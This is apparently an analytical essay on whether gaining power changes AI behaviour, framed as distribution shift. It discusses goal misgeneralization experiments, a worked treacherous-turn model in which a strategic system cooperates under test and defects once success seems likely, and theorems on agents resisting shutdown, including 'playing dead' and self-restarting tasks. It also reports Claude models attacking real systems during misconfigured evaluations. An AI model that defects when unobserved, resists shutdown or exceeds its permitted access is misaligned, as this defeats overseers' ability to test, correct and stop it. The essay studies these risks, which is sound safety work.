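People make confident predictions about situations they have never sampled. Carlsmith is quite sure that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had one. Importance weighting couldn't support this prediction either. Carlsmith's confidence rests on an assumption about how people like Bob behave in new situations, which long experience with people supports. Developers need a similarly well-supported assumption about AI systems, but only for the dangerous inputs a system will actually face.

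One way to get it is to practice on safe shifts. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a system has never dealt with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. In every task it could press a button for extra computing power that would help it, but its developers have trained it not to. To predict whether it will press the button when it first encounters Dolphins fans, the developers can leave fans of other teams out of training and then test the system on them. If it never presses the button in these tests, they have little reason to expect it to do so with Dolphins fans. The method depends on the untested group being like the groups used for practice. Carlsmith concedes that real power might be unlike anything developers can study safely.

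Good behavior in tests is even weaker evidence of later behavior if the system knows which situations its developers can test and wants to reach one they can't.

Developers could also try to make a system believe that it has a dangerous option when it doesn't, which Carlsmith calls a fake rogue option. In the purchasing example, they would send the message about a $50,000 limit without changing the payment system. Because a policy responds to what it observes, a fake that looks exactly like the real thing lets developers sample the missing region at no risk, but a fake that the system can recognize is just another safe input. Carlsmith doesn't think developers can count on fooling systems smarter than themselves, although tools for manipulating a system's internal picture of the world might help.

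People disagree about how much comfort to take from today's systems. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, complains that people who worry about alignment count bad behavior on unfamiliar inputs as evidence that the problem is hard, but don't count good behavior as evidence that it is easy. He thinks current models have dispositions toward good behavior that generalize fairly well, though not perfectly. He was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he wrote this, and he expected Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book he was criticizing, to reply that the generalization that matters most differs in important ways. The Dolphins example supports both sides. Each success on an unfamiliar input makes the next one more likely, but how much more likely depends on how similar the inputs are, and few of the successes so far involved an option to seize power.

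### Three ways a fixed policy can respond

If the third premise is true, the gain doesn't change the policy, so the system responds to any input as it would have before the gain. A tester could check this by giving the old system the new observations. But we can't infer from this what the policy will output, because training corrected it only on inputs that came up in training.

There are three broad possibilities. The purchasing agent's good behavior may carry over, so that it sends the $20,000 order for desks to a manager. Its competence may break down, so that it misreads a five-digit limit and orders four hundred desks for forty people. Or it may shop as skillfully as before, but for things the company doesn't want. For example, it may have learned in training to get the staff whatever the payment system would accept, which at a limit of $500 was almost the same as buying what they needed.

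Ngo and colleagues distinguish capability misgeneralization, in which a system stops acting competently, from goal misgeneralization, in which it competently pursues the wrong goal. Better skills can fix the first problem but worsen the second. They describe a system that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that judges how good those results are. Improving the predictions would reduce mistakes, but if the judgments are wrong, the same improvement makes the system better at reaching the wrong result.

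Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal definition. Let τ be a trajectory, meaning the sequence of states and actions in an episode. They compare two explanations for it:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over reward functions R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over fixed policies d

The first line describes an agent pursuing a reward function R, where η(R) is the prior plausibility of R. The second line describes a policy d that runs without pursuing anything. Goal misgeneralization occurs if p_agent is higher than p_device on average in the new environment and the agent's reward there is low. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition leaves "low" unspecified. This is a serious gap for an agent with new power, because one bad order among thousands might ruin the company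 while barely lowering the average reward.

Langosco and colleagues also name two necessary conditions. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. Restrictions on power are a likely source of such proxies. While the payment system blocks every large order, the goals "buy what the company wants" and "buy whatever goes through" lead to nearly the same purchases.

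#### CoinRun

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralization is Langosco and colleagues' experiment with the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past obstacles and enemies, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which in training had always led to the coin.

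By the standard definitions this is a covariate shift, because the coin is visible on the screen, the right action is to get it wherever it is, and the policy is fixed. The experiment therefore shows that the third response can happen. It doesn't test a gain in power, because the agent could do the same things before and after the shift.

Another of their games comes closer. The agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, and in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent then often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. It had learned to pursue keys, which had been valuable only as a means of opening chests. Ngo and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen with resources in general, since so many real tasks require them.

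Studies have found that more varied training often prevents the failure. Langosco and colleagues showed that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels helped a great deal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a method that finds training levels where the agent's score is furthest below the best possible. These tend to be levels where the proxy and the goal disagree. All three remedies need training examples that separate the goal from the proxy. Such examples are easy to make for a coin, but for catastrophic power, developers would need safe examples that separate loyalty from obedience under constraint.

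The agent in *CoinRun* (2023), by contrast, kept learning in the test levels but received no information about reward there. It reportedly went for the coin. Its policy was no longer fixed, so the result concerns a system that adapts after the shift.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let the agent hand control to an expert when it seemed uncertain. The agent scored higher, but it mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Using a standard anomaly detector to decide when to ask did no better than asking at random. To find out why, they trained a separate system on the test levels to decide when to ask. Given the raw image, it asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Given only the agent's internal state, it asked 6.1% of the time with the coin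 present and 13.4% with it absent, apparently because it had learned to ask near ledges. They concluded that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

This complicates the first premise, because the agent could observe the coin but its policy did not use that information. A system could likewise receive a message about its new power and act as though nothing had changed. That would be good for the developer, but only until further training taught the system to use the message.

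Plaut summarizes follow-up work that again found simple rules for when to ask for help more effective than sophisticated detectors. The most successful rule was to ask with a fixed probability at every step, which works in CoinRun because running to the wrong place does no harm. He notes that an agent whose wrong goal is harmful from the start is more worrying.

#### Predicting the goal from the training

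A policy's behavior on new inputs may be easier to predict than these results suggest. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colors in mazes. Some agents learned one goal, and others learned two in succession. Each agent then faced pairs of objects in 276 new environments, where its training had not specified which object to choose.

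They gave each object a score for each agent and predicted that the agent would more often pick the object with the higher score. These predictions were right for about 90% of held-out pairs, so the agents' preferences had a consistent order. Goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second. The order of the stages could also change the result, because an existing preference for one feature made agents slower to learn another.

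Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts these preferences from the training history. But which feature an agent prefers depends on details. In their mazes, shape usually mattered more than color. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem, which matched the original line's color, 89% of the time. Predicting how a system will use new power requires a similar assumption about which goals its training tends to produce. Krakovna and Kramár make such an assumption in their theorem on whether trained agents avoid shutdown.

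### The treacherous turn

A single fixed rule can produce what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, even though the turn looks like a dramatic change in the system. Suppose a system assigns a value of 100 to a successful defection, 0 to a failed one and 60 to continued cooperation. If it estimates the chance of a successful defection as q, defecting has an expected value of 100q, so the system defects when q is above 0.6.

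| Estimated chance of success | Loyal policy | Strategic policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (training) | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 20% (later tests) | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 70% (after the gain in power) | Cooperates | Defects |

The strategic policy is the same function in every row. The value of 60 can include the prospect of a better chance later, so the system may also pass up opportunities that look good to its developers. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system might turn down an available option for this reason.

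Ngo and colleagues explain how such a policy could survive training. Suppose a system has a goal that differs from what its trainers reward. If it pursues only immediate results, it acts on its goal during training and gets low reward, so training changes it. If it plans far ahead, it may do what the trainers reward, because they will then be more likely to trust and deploy it, and training will be less likely to alter its goal. Training then rewards the good behavior and leaves the goal that motivated it in place.

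They acknowledge that such a large change in behavior seems odd under the usual assumption that training and later inputs come from the same distribution. They answer that even a tiny difference is enough if the system can detect it and has a reason to act on it. As an early illustration, they asked GPT-4 whether news articles could have been in its pretraining data, and it classified all of them correctly. This falls far short of recognizing an opportunity to defect, and they note that they tested only whether GPT-4 could spot text from outside its pretraining data.

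#### What has failed to generalize

By the definitions, a treacherous turn in response to visible power is a failure under covariate shift, because the designers wanted cooperation both before and after the system gained power. The system's goal is the same, its skills still work, and its estimate of its chances may be accurate. But the pattern that the developers saw in its behavior didn't carry over, because the system was never following that pattern as a rule.

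The CoinRun agent was also following its own rule throughout, but it went wrong because it ignored where the coin was, and a better representation of the level might have helped. Better perception would not fix a treacherous system, which goes wrong because it notices what has changed, and would only help it choose when to defect.

For the same reason, more ordinary testing may not help. Suppose developers think there is a 1% chance that their system is strategic and a 99% chance that it is loyal. If both kinds of system would pass every safe test, passing doesn't help tell them apart, and the chance is still 1% after a million passes. In practice, a strategic system might slip up, or its developers might change its incentives so that it reveals itself, and then the tests would provide some evidence.

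Calling a treacherous turn a distribution shift explains when it happens but not why. A loyal system would go through the same shift and continue to cooperate, as Carlsmith expects of Bob. The two systems differ in what they learned in training, and the label still helps developers find that difference. If the policy is fixed, the disposition to defect exists before the gain in power, so developers can look for it in advance by examining the system's internal workings or by presenting it with convincing fake opportunities to defect. They would have less reason to do so if they thought power itself changed the system.

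However, the term "covariate shift" also fits a system that has no plan to defect. Carlsmith considers systems that follow instructions on every safe input and hide nothing, but might still go rogue when they first have the option, because the new situation raises considerations that never arose before. This is also a covariate shift, since the policy is fixed and the input is new. But such a system isn't trying to mislead anyone, so its behavior under milder shifts is genuine evidence, and the method from the Dolphins example has a better chance of working. Developers can't tell which of these two kinds of system they have just from knowing that they face a covariate shift.

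## Two formal results on behavior in unfamiliar situations

Two theorems predict behavior in unfamiliar situations, but both rely on strong assumptions. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider an agent in a situation completely unlike its training and conclude that it will probably avoid shutdown. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, ask whether an agent that shuts down willingly will still do so after a slight change in its environment. Both papers treat resistance to shutdown as the test of power-seeking, since an agent can't use power while it is off.

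### Goals that fit the training

Turner and colleagues proved their theorems about reward functions in general. Krakovna and Kramar note that developers choose an agent's training to shape its goals, so the theorems don't show which goals a trained agent will have. They therefore consider only goals that fit the training.

Krakovna and Kramar divide the states of a Markov decision process into those the agent visited in training and those it didn't. A reward function is training-compatible if, in every visited state, the trained agent takes the best action according to that function. In CoinRun, a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level are both compatible. They assume that the agent learns one of the compatible reward functions as its goal and that each is equally likely.

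The agent then enters a state it has never visited. One of its actions leads to shutdown, which is also an unvisited state, and the others keep it running. Training never tested the rewards that a goal assigns to unvisited states, so a compatible goal stays compatible if we swap the rewards of two such states, and the proof relies on these swaps.

#### The visit count

A recurrent state is one that the agent has some way of returning to again and again. The agent collects the reward of the shutdown state once, but it can collect the reward of a recurrent state on every visit. To compare the two, Krakovna and Kramar define the expected discounted visit count:

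V = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) × 1(agent is in the recurrent state at step t) ], summed over t = 1, 2, 3, ...

The term 1(...) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent can reach the state at step 3 and then stay there. The sum, which is a discounted count of visits, is then γ² + γ³ + ... = γ²/(1 − γ). This count is 0.5 at a discount factor of 0.5 and 8.1 at 0.9. The proof requires a count above 1, which is the count for a single visit at the first step. The state meets this requirement only if the discount factor is above about 0.62.

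#### The swap

In the table, every state except shutdown and this recurrent state has zero reward. The value of shutting down is the shutdown state's reward, and the value of staying on is the recurrent state's reward times the visit count. Swapping the two rewards in the first goal gives the second, and swapping them in the third gives the fourth.

| Reward for shutdown | Reward per visit to the recurrent state | Value of staying on, γ = 0.9 | Choice | Value of staying on, γ = 0.5 | Choice |
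|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 8.1 | Shut down | 0.5 | Shut down |
| 1 | 10 | 81 | Stay on | 5 | Stay on |
| 5 | 4 | 32.4 | Stay on | 2 | Shut down |
| 4 | 5 | 40.5 | Stay on | 2.5 | Shut down |

At 0.9, only the goal with 10 for shutdown favors shutting down, and the swap turns it into a goal that favors staying on. The swap always has this effect when the count is above 1. If shutting down is best, its reward must be larger than the recurrent state's, so the swap moves the larger reward to the recurrent state, where the agent can collect more of it. At 0.5 the argument fails, because the goals with rewards of 5 and 4 favor shutdown in either order.

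With one qualifying recurrent state, every compatible goal that favors shutdown has a twin that avoids it, so at least half of the compatible goals that aren't indifferent to shutdown avoid it. With n such states there are n swaps, and each puts the large reward in a different place. The position of the large reward identifies the swap, so no two shutdown goals can share a twin. Each goal that favors shutdown therefore corresponds to at least n that avoid it, and the share of these goals that avoid shutdown is at least n/(n + 1), which is 90% with nine recurrent states and 99% with ninety-nine. As the discount factor approaches 1, the visit count of every recurrent state grows without limit, so all the reachable ones eventually qualify.

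### What the theorem assumes

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and say they would like to see later work relax them:

- The agent learns a goal in training.
- Training picks this goal at random from the compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- No state from training is reachable from the new state.

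The assumption about negative rewards affects the answer. Gunter and colleagues mention an earlier result that an agent turns itself off as soon as it can if it gets a reward of zero for being off and a negative reward in every other state.

It also matters that shutdown gives its reward only once. In Turner and colleagues' example with three starting states, shutdown gave its reward at every step. With that convention and a discount factor of 0.9, shutdown's count would be 10, more than the recurrent state's 8.1, and the swap could fail. A goal with rewards of 1 for shutdown and 1.1 for the recurrent state, for example, would favor shutdown both before and after the swap. The problem shrinks as the discount factor approaches 1.

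The theorem also assumes that competence carries over, since the agent must act well on its goal in a place it has never seen. Its conclusion concerns only shutdown. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that several such theorems, including this one, establish that agents will avoid being switched off but not that they will pursue power. An agent could decline to shut down and then only wait in its recurrent state.

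#### Whether a gain in power fits

The requirement that no training state be reachable describes a very large shift. CoinRun meets it, because a level with the coin in the middle never turns into a level with the coin at the end. A gain in power usually doesn't meet it. For example, a purchasing agent with a new limit of $50,000 can still order $200 worth of paper, as it did in training.

We could make the reachability assumption true by counting the spending limit as part of the state. If the company never lowers the limit again, every later state includes a number that was in no training state, so the agent can't return to any training state. But then an order for paper under the new limit is an entirely unfamiliar event, and a randomly chosen goal may value it quite differently from the same order under the old limit. Adding detail to the states makes the reachability assumption easier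 to satisfy but makes it harder to believe that goals are chosen at random.

The swap seems to require weaker assumptions than the paper makes. It works if the agent could not reach either shutdown or the recurrent state in training. If the agent could have reached a state but never did, that choice is some evidence of how it values the state. The swap still works if the agent can return to familiar states, because rewards are never negative and the extra options can only make staying on more attractive. An agent that gains access can easily end up with new recurrent states, such as renewing a contract every month.

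Shutdown is the harder case because the developers may have practiced switching the agent off during training. Shutdown is then a visited state, and changing its reward could contradict what the agent did in training. This violates one of the theorem's premises, so the theorem as proved doesn't cover such an agent unless shutdown after the gain in power differs enough to count as a new state.

### Thorstad's objection

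Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the mathematics but thinks it implausible that training picks goals at random. Suppose you come across somebody's unattended pet albino snake. You could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. You have never been in this situation, but you would walk away, and adding more options would barely change that. If your goals in new situations were drawn at random, a goal that favors walking away would be no more likely than a matching goal that favors theft. The chance that you walk away would be at most a half, and it would fall with each extra option.

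People avoid this because they apply what they have learned about theft to albino snakes, and Thorstad argues that today's leading models do the same. These models learn to represent features of a situation, such as snakes and stealing, and respond to those features when they appear in a new combination. A model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Likewise, an agent that has learned to honor shutdown requests may honor them in a new state, particularly if the request is urgent and comes with good reasons. Thorstad grants that behavior in unfamiliar situations is imperfect and that current training may include too little experience of shutdown requests, but he says the theorem provides no evidence for that worry.

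The set-up also leaves out whether anyone has asked the agent to stop. Thorstad, objecting to a different shutdown theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, gives the example of his own dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. Krakovna and Kramar's new state could include a request, but this wouldn't change their result, because the rewards that follow are drawn at random and don't depend on the request. The request would matter a great deal to an agent that had learned anything about requests.

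Experiments on small agents also count against the random draw. Brown and Young predicted their agents' choices in new mazes far better than chance, which would have been impossible if the agents' goals had been random outside training. In CoinRun, most of the reward functions that fit the agent's training would have sent it somewhere other than the end of the level, because they can assign any rewards to levels with the coin in a new place. Krakovna and Kramar mention only the coin and the end of the level when they describe the compatible goals in CoinRun, though their formal set is far larger. Those two goals are based on the sort of features Thorstad has in mind.

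#### The wrong features

A natural reply to Thorstad is that an agent may learn features that generalize but are the wrong ones. The CoinRun agent's behavior was predictable because it relied on a feature, and it still missed the coin. A purchasing agent that always stopped when a manager told it to might have learned to honor such requests, or it might have learned to stop when continuing would achieve nothing. Both would produce the same behavior in training if managers there could always enforce their requests.

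The material for this reply is older than Thorstad's paper, since Krakovna and Kramar had already cited Langosco and colleagues' experiment as a case of goal misgeneralization. Neither group was answering Thorstad or using the experiment to defend a random draw of goals, so applying their work to his objection is an inference.

The reply also contradicts the assumption it was meant to defend. If features determine the goal, then some compatible goals are much more likely than others, and the share of compatible goals that lead a system to avoid shutdown no longer gives the probability that it will. Carlsmith adds that an AI system's concepts don't have to match human ones as long as it behaves safely on the dangerous inputs it actually encounters, so some wrong features would do no harm.

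Suppose there are nine qualifying recurrent states and the agent has learned, with probability p, to honor shutdown requests everywhere. If it hasn't, its goal is drawn at random. Overall, the probability that it avoids shutdown is at least (1 − p) × 90%.

| Chance p that it learned to honor requests | Chance that it avoids shutdown |
|---|---|
| 0 | At least 90% |
| 50% | At least 45% |
| 95% | At least 4.5% |

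The theorem supplies the 90%, but most of the variation comes from p, which depends on how real training works. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) lists the theorem among theoretical work suggesting that misaligned agents might resist shutdown. The theorem shows that fitting the training data isn't enough to rule out such resistance, but it gives no reason to expect it in nine agents out of ten.

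### When a small change preserves shutdown

Gunter and colleagues begin with an agent known to be safe. They designate some states as safe, meaning the agent can't leave them once it has entered. The simplest case is a single shutdown state. A policy is within ε of optimal if its expected total reward from every state is less than ε below the best possible.

Suppose every policy within ε of optimal reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average. By their theorem, there is then a distance δ such that, in any environment closer to the original than δ, every policy within ε/2 of optimal reaches a safe state in at most N + 1 steps on average. The guarantee also requires that no state closely resemble shutdown without being safe. If the change in environment is small enough, the increase in N and the reduction in ε can both be as small as one likes.

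This theorem applies to any policy that is close to optimal after the change, so the policy doesn't have to stay fixed. Gunter and colleagues suggest using it for systems that keep learning after the safety analysis is over. But the reward function that the agent is optimizing has to be known, and it has to carry over to the new environment with little change. The theorem therefore doesn't solve goal misgeneralization, though developers who know that an agent is pursuing the wrong goal can still apply it if that goal leads the agent to shut down.

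#### Measuring the distance

The measure of distance is a bisimulation metric. Two states are close if every action brings a similar immediate reward in both and leads to states that are themselves close. For a state s in the first environment and a state s′ in the second, the distance d is

d(s, s′) = the maximum over actions a of [ c_R × |R(s, a) − R′(s′, a)| + c_T × W(a) ]

The first term compares immediate rewards. In the second, W(a) is the "earth mover's distance" between the two probability distributions over next states. This is the smallest total of probability moved times distance moved that turns one distribution into the other. The definition is recursive, because the distance between two states depends on the distances between the states that follow, but it has exactly one solution. The weights c_R and c_T add up to 1 and set how much the present matters compared with the future.

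To compare whole environments, we match each state with its closest counterpart in the other environment and take the distance between the worst-matched pair. A single state without a good counterpart therefore makes two environments far apart.

#### A button that starts to pay

A small invented example shows how a gain in power affects this measure. An agent has one job. It gets a reward of 1 for finishing the job, then shuts down for good. It can also press a button, which gives no reward and changes nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to finish at once. Any policy whose value is within 0.05 of the best policy's stops in fewer than two steps on average.

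The gain in power consists of connecting the button, so that each press pays an amount r. We set c_R to 0.1 and c_T to 0.9, following the rule that Gunter and colleagues use in one of their own examples. Finishing the job adds nothing to the distance between the old working state and the new one, since its pay and its result are the same. Pressing the button adds 0.1 × r for the difference in pay. The agent then stays where it is, so the same distance applies again with a weight of 0.9:

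d = 0.1r + 0.9d

The solution is d = r. The old shutdown state is no closer to the new working state, so the distance between the two environments is also r. If r is negative, the distance is |r|. Pressing forever is worth r/(1 − 0.9), or 10r.

| Pay per press | Distance from the original | Value of pressing forever | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | Finish at once |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | Press forever |
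| 10 | 10 | 100 | Press forever |
| −10 | 10 | −100 | Finish at once |

A button that gives a reward of 10 turns an agent that stops after one step into one that never stops. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because δ is always below 1. In the proof, δ is less than half the distance between the two original states, which is 0.1 here, so none of the four changes is small enough for the guarantee. Measuring rewards in smaller units wouldn't make them small enough, since the limit on δ would shrink as well.

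The last row shows that a large distance doesn't necessarily mean danger. Adding a button with a penalty of 10 per press moves the environment just as far from the original, but no sensible agent would press it. The distance is still large because the metric takes the maximum over all actions, including those the agent would never choose. A large distance therefore means only that the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

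New access often looks like the third row, since people usually give a system a new tool to make something valuable possible. For a system that optimizes a known reward, one such tool can be a large change even if everything else stays the same.

#### Playing dead

A small distance can be misleading too. Gunter and colleagues show this with a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can escape. They call this "playing dead" and compare it to the behavior of digital organisms in experiments on simulated evolution.

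In our example, suppose pressing the button at work gives no reward, and finishing the job puts the agent to sleep instead of shutting it down. While asleep, the agent can press the button at each step for a reward of 0.001, with a 0.001 chance of waking up back at work. It sleeps for 1,000 steps on average and then does the job again. The new environment is about 0.002 from the original, closer than in any row of the table, but the agent never shuts down for good. Lowering both the reward and the chance of waking brings the environments as close together as we like.

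In Gunter and colleagues' construction, every route to shutdown leads to the lookalike state, so no policy could reach real shutdown. A company could cause something similar by letting its agent schedule tasks, including one that restarts the agent. This new permission might add almost nothing to the agent's reward. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring every unsafe state to be at least √δ from the safe ones. Developers would have to check this condition separately, because a small overall distance doesn't guarantee it.

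#### Stopping is not the same as being safe

Gunter and colleagues also point out that their definition of safety is weak. Any environment meets it if each step carries a small chance of shutdown, say one in a million. The agent will then stop after a million steps on average, which nobody would consider a solution. An agent may also resist shutdown for a while and do damage before it stops. The permitted changes may be too small to matter in practice, and the metric takes a lot of computation when there are many states.

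### The result for fixed policies

Their separate result for fixed policies better matches a trained language model, which need not be optimal for any reward function. A state consists of the model's embedding of its input (a list of numbers representing the text) plus facts about the world that the model can't see. The actions are the words or word fragments it can produce, and the policy is the model itself. Safety is now the probability that the system ever reaches a safe state, so a tiny chance of bad behavior doesn't make it unsafe. Developers can estimate this probability by running the system many times in a sandbox.

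The size of a change has two parts. The first is how far the embeddings move, multiplied by an upper bound on how quickly the model's output can vary with its input. The second is how much the effects of the model's actions change. Both kinds of gain in the purchasing example therefore count as changes. Telling the agent about its new limit moves the embeddings. If the company lifts the limit in secret, the embeddings stay the same at first, but the same order has a different effect.

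For small enough changes, the probability of reaching a safe state falls by less than B times the size of the change, where

B = k(1 + k) × (number of safe states), with k = 1/(1 − λ)

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities among the states from which the system can still reach safety. If there is only one such state, λ is the chance of staying in it for another step, and k is the average number of steps before the system leaves.

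With a single safe state, B is 6 for an average of 2 steps and 10,100 for an average of 100 steps. A change of size 0.00001 could lower the chance of shutdown by up to 0.006 percentage points in the first case and about 10 percentage points in the second, so the guarantee is weakest for systems that run for a long time before they stop.

It also gets weaker as models improve. A more capable model is better at telling a test from real use, so its embeddings of the two are further apart even when the texts look alike to a person. Gunter and colleagues note that developers can at least measure the embeddings directly and notice when this happens.

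### Small steps and large ones

Although small changes preserve shutdown, dividing a large gain in power into many small ones doesn't guarantee that the agent will still shut down. If the reward for pressing the button rises from 0 to 0.2 in tiny steps, then once it passes 0.1, pressing forever becomes worth more than finishing the job, and an agent that used to stop at once never stops.

The theorem remains true throughout because the safety margin runs out before the best policy changes. At a reward of 0.096, the best policy still finishes and stops, but pressing forever is worth 0.96. That is within 0.05 of optimal, so the original guarantee for all policies in that range has already failed. A developer who increases power gradually would therefore have to measure the margin again after each step, which for a real system requires knowing what the system is trying to achieve.

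Raising the purchasing agent's limit from $500 to $505 may be a small enough change for the stability results to apply, though this is hard to check from the proofs. Raising it to $50,000 or adding a tool for signing contracts is probably too large a change. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is meant for large changes, but as stated it doesn't apply to an agent that can still do its old work. A version that did apply would still need an assumption about which goals training tends to produce. Together, the two papers support continuity under small shifts, but their prediction for large gains in power depends on that assumption.

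## More power as concept shift

When the company lifts the purchasing agent's spending limit without telling it (change B), the agent's observations stay the same, but some of its old actions are no longer right. This is a concept shift by the standard definitions, because the correct output for the same input has changed.

There are two grounds for saying that a gain in power can make the same observation call for a different action: the system's power is missing from its input, and the norm itself depends on power. For example, a ministry clerk may accept a lunch invitation from a construction firm, but a minister who awards building contracts may not accept the same invitation.

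The second ground does not establish a concept shift if we count the minister's office as part of the input. She knows that she is a minister, so she observes her office, and the rule for ministers existed before her promotion. The promotion is then a covariate shift, because it puts her in a new situation that already had a correct answer. It would be a concept shift only if the rule changed as well.

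González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, describe the general form of such a change, in which somebody moves the threshold above which a value counts as positive. Suppose a company wants a manager to review every order above $1,000. It then puts the agent in charge of fifty offices and lowers the threshold to $300, because the agent could now repeat any mistake fifty times. A $400 order looks the same as before, but it now needs a manager's review. Telling the agent about the fifty offices would not tell it the new threshold.

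### A silent change in numbers

In the earlier example of the $2,000 printer, submitting the order while the limit holds costs $1 of the manager's time for the review. Asking first costs $5 because it takes a longer exchange.

The company then silently lifts the limit. One in ten orders of this size is a mistake. The manager used to catch these mistakes, but each one now wastes the full $2,000. Submitting therefore loses 10% × $2,000 = $200 on average, while asking still costs $5.

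| Situation | Cost of submitting | Cost of asking first | Correct action | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit holds | $1 | $5 | Submit | Submits |
| Limit silently lifted | $200 | $5 | Ask first | Submits |

The correct action is now to ask, but the policy still submits the order. The exact share of mistaken orders hardly matters, because asking is correct whenever more than 0.25% of these orders are mistaken. Below that share, submitting would still be correct, so there would be no concept shift.

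No policy that responds only to this observation could be right both times, since it has to treat the same input in the same way. The designers can still choose which error they prefer. If they think there is a chance q that somebody has lifted the limit, submitting has an expected cost of

(1 − q) × $1 + q × $200,

which is more than $5 once q is above about 2%. Designers who expect silent changes more often than that should train the agent to ask. They would then pay $4 too much for every order while the limit holds, as a kind of insurance.

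### Unchanged behavior that has become wrong

If a gain in power is a concept shift, a fixed policy will keep behaving as before, at least until the consequences show up in its observations, and that behavior will now be wrong. In a treacherous turn, the system instead notices its new power and changes its behavior.

A monitor that checks only for changes in behavior would miss the problem in change B. If the agent handles twenty such orders a month, its log contains twenty submissions both before and after the change, while the expected cost rises from $20 to $4,000. Comparing old and new inputs wouldn't reveal the problem either. The company would have to examine the orders' results, such as the value of unwanted goods, or check which orders the payment system now accepts.

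Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which something similar happened by accident. Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Breaking into a server can be the assigned task in a simulated exercise, but the same commands on the open internet are an attack on someone's property.

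Anthropic began to review its transcripts on July 23, 2026, after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. It selected about 141,000 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts that included an incident from January, which Anthropic found only in August. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

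These searches started from access, which makes sense when the behavior is normal for a hacking exercise. The evaluations ran without the monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse, so the delay is weak evidence of how well that monitoring would have worked.

### Which variables count as input

The main objection to calling change B a concept shift is that the label depends on which variables count as input. If the limit is one of them, the correct action is to submit a $2,000 order when the limit applies and to ask first when there is no limit. Both answers were correct before the change and still are. The change only made situations without a limit common, so the same events at the company count as a covariate shift under this description.

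The same thing happens with real data. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. It was right 70% of the time there but only 61% in Maryland. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland, so people with the same recorded characteristics had different chances of having a job in the two states. When they added education and trained a new model, again only on West Virginia data, it was right 70% of the time in Maryland.

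Tasche proved that a covariate shift stays a covariate shift after variables are left out if the remaining inputs are "sufficient", meaning that the missing variables would not have improved predictions of the correct output in training. This holds for every later distribution without new inputs. If the remaining inputs aren't sufficient, it fails for at least some later distributions.

This theorem doesn't cover new inputs, and the absence of a limit is a new input for the purchasing agent. We therefore can't use the theorem to conclude that leaving out the limit is safe, even though knowing about a limit that held throughout training would not have improved any prediction there.

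#### Why the choice is not arbitrary

X should contain only the variables the agent receives, because a policy is a function of its inputs. A limit that appears only in an engineer's notes can't affect what the agent does. If the agent receives the limit, one policy can be right both before and after the change, and the developers can try to train it. Otherwise, no such policy exists. The engineer's fuller description is useful for deciding what to tell the agent, but it describes a different learning problem.

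The same event can therefore be a concept shift for the original agent and a covariate shift for a copy that can look up the payment system's settings. This is a reason to name the system's inputs whenever we classify a gain in power.

Developers may also hide a system's power from it so that it can't behave well only when its power is low. Cai and colleagues studied a loosely similar method for classifying satellite images, which trains a model to represent images so that old and new ones are hard to tell apart. Compared with ordinary training, the method reduced errors from unfamiliar inputs but increased errors from a changed relation between the representation and the correct answer. Overall, it did no better on the new images.

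By analogy, an agent that can't tell real power from a test can't wait until it has real power to behave badly, but it also can't take extra care when its mistakes would have real consequences. Hiding power from the agent replaces covariate shift with concept shift, which is worthwhile only if the right action is the same in both situations.

#### A system that could infer its power but doesn't

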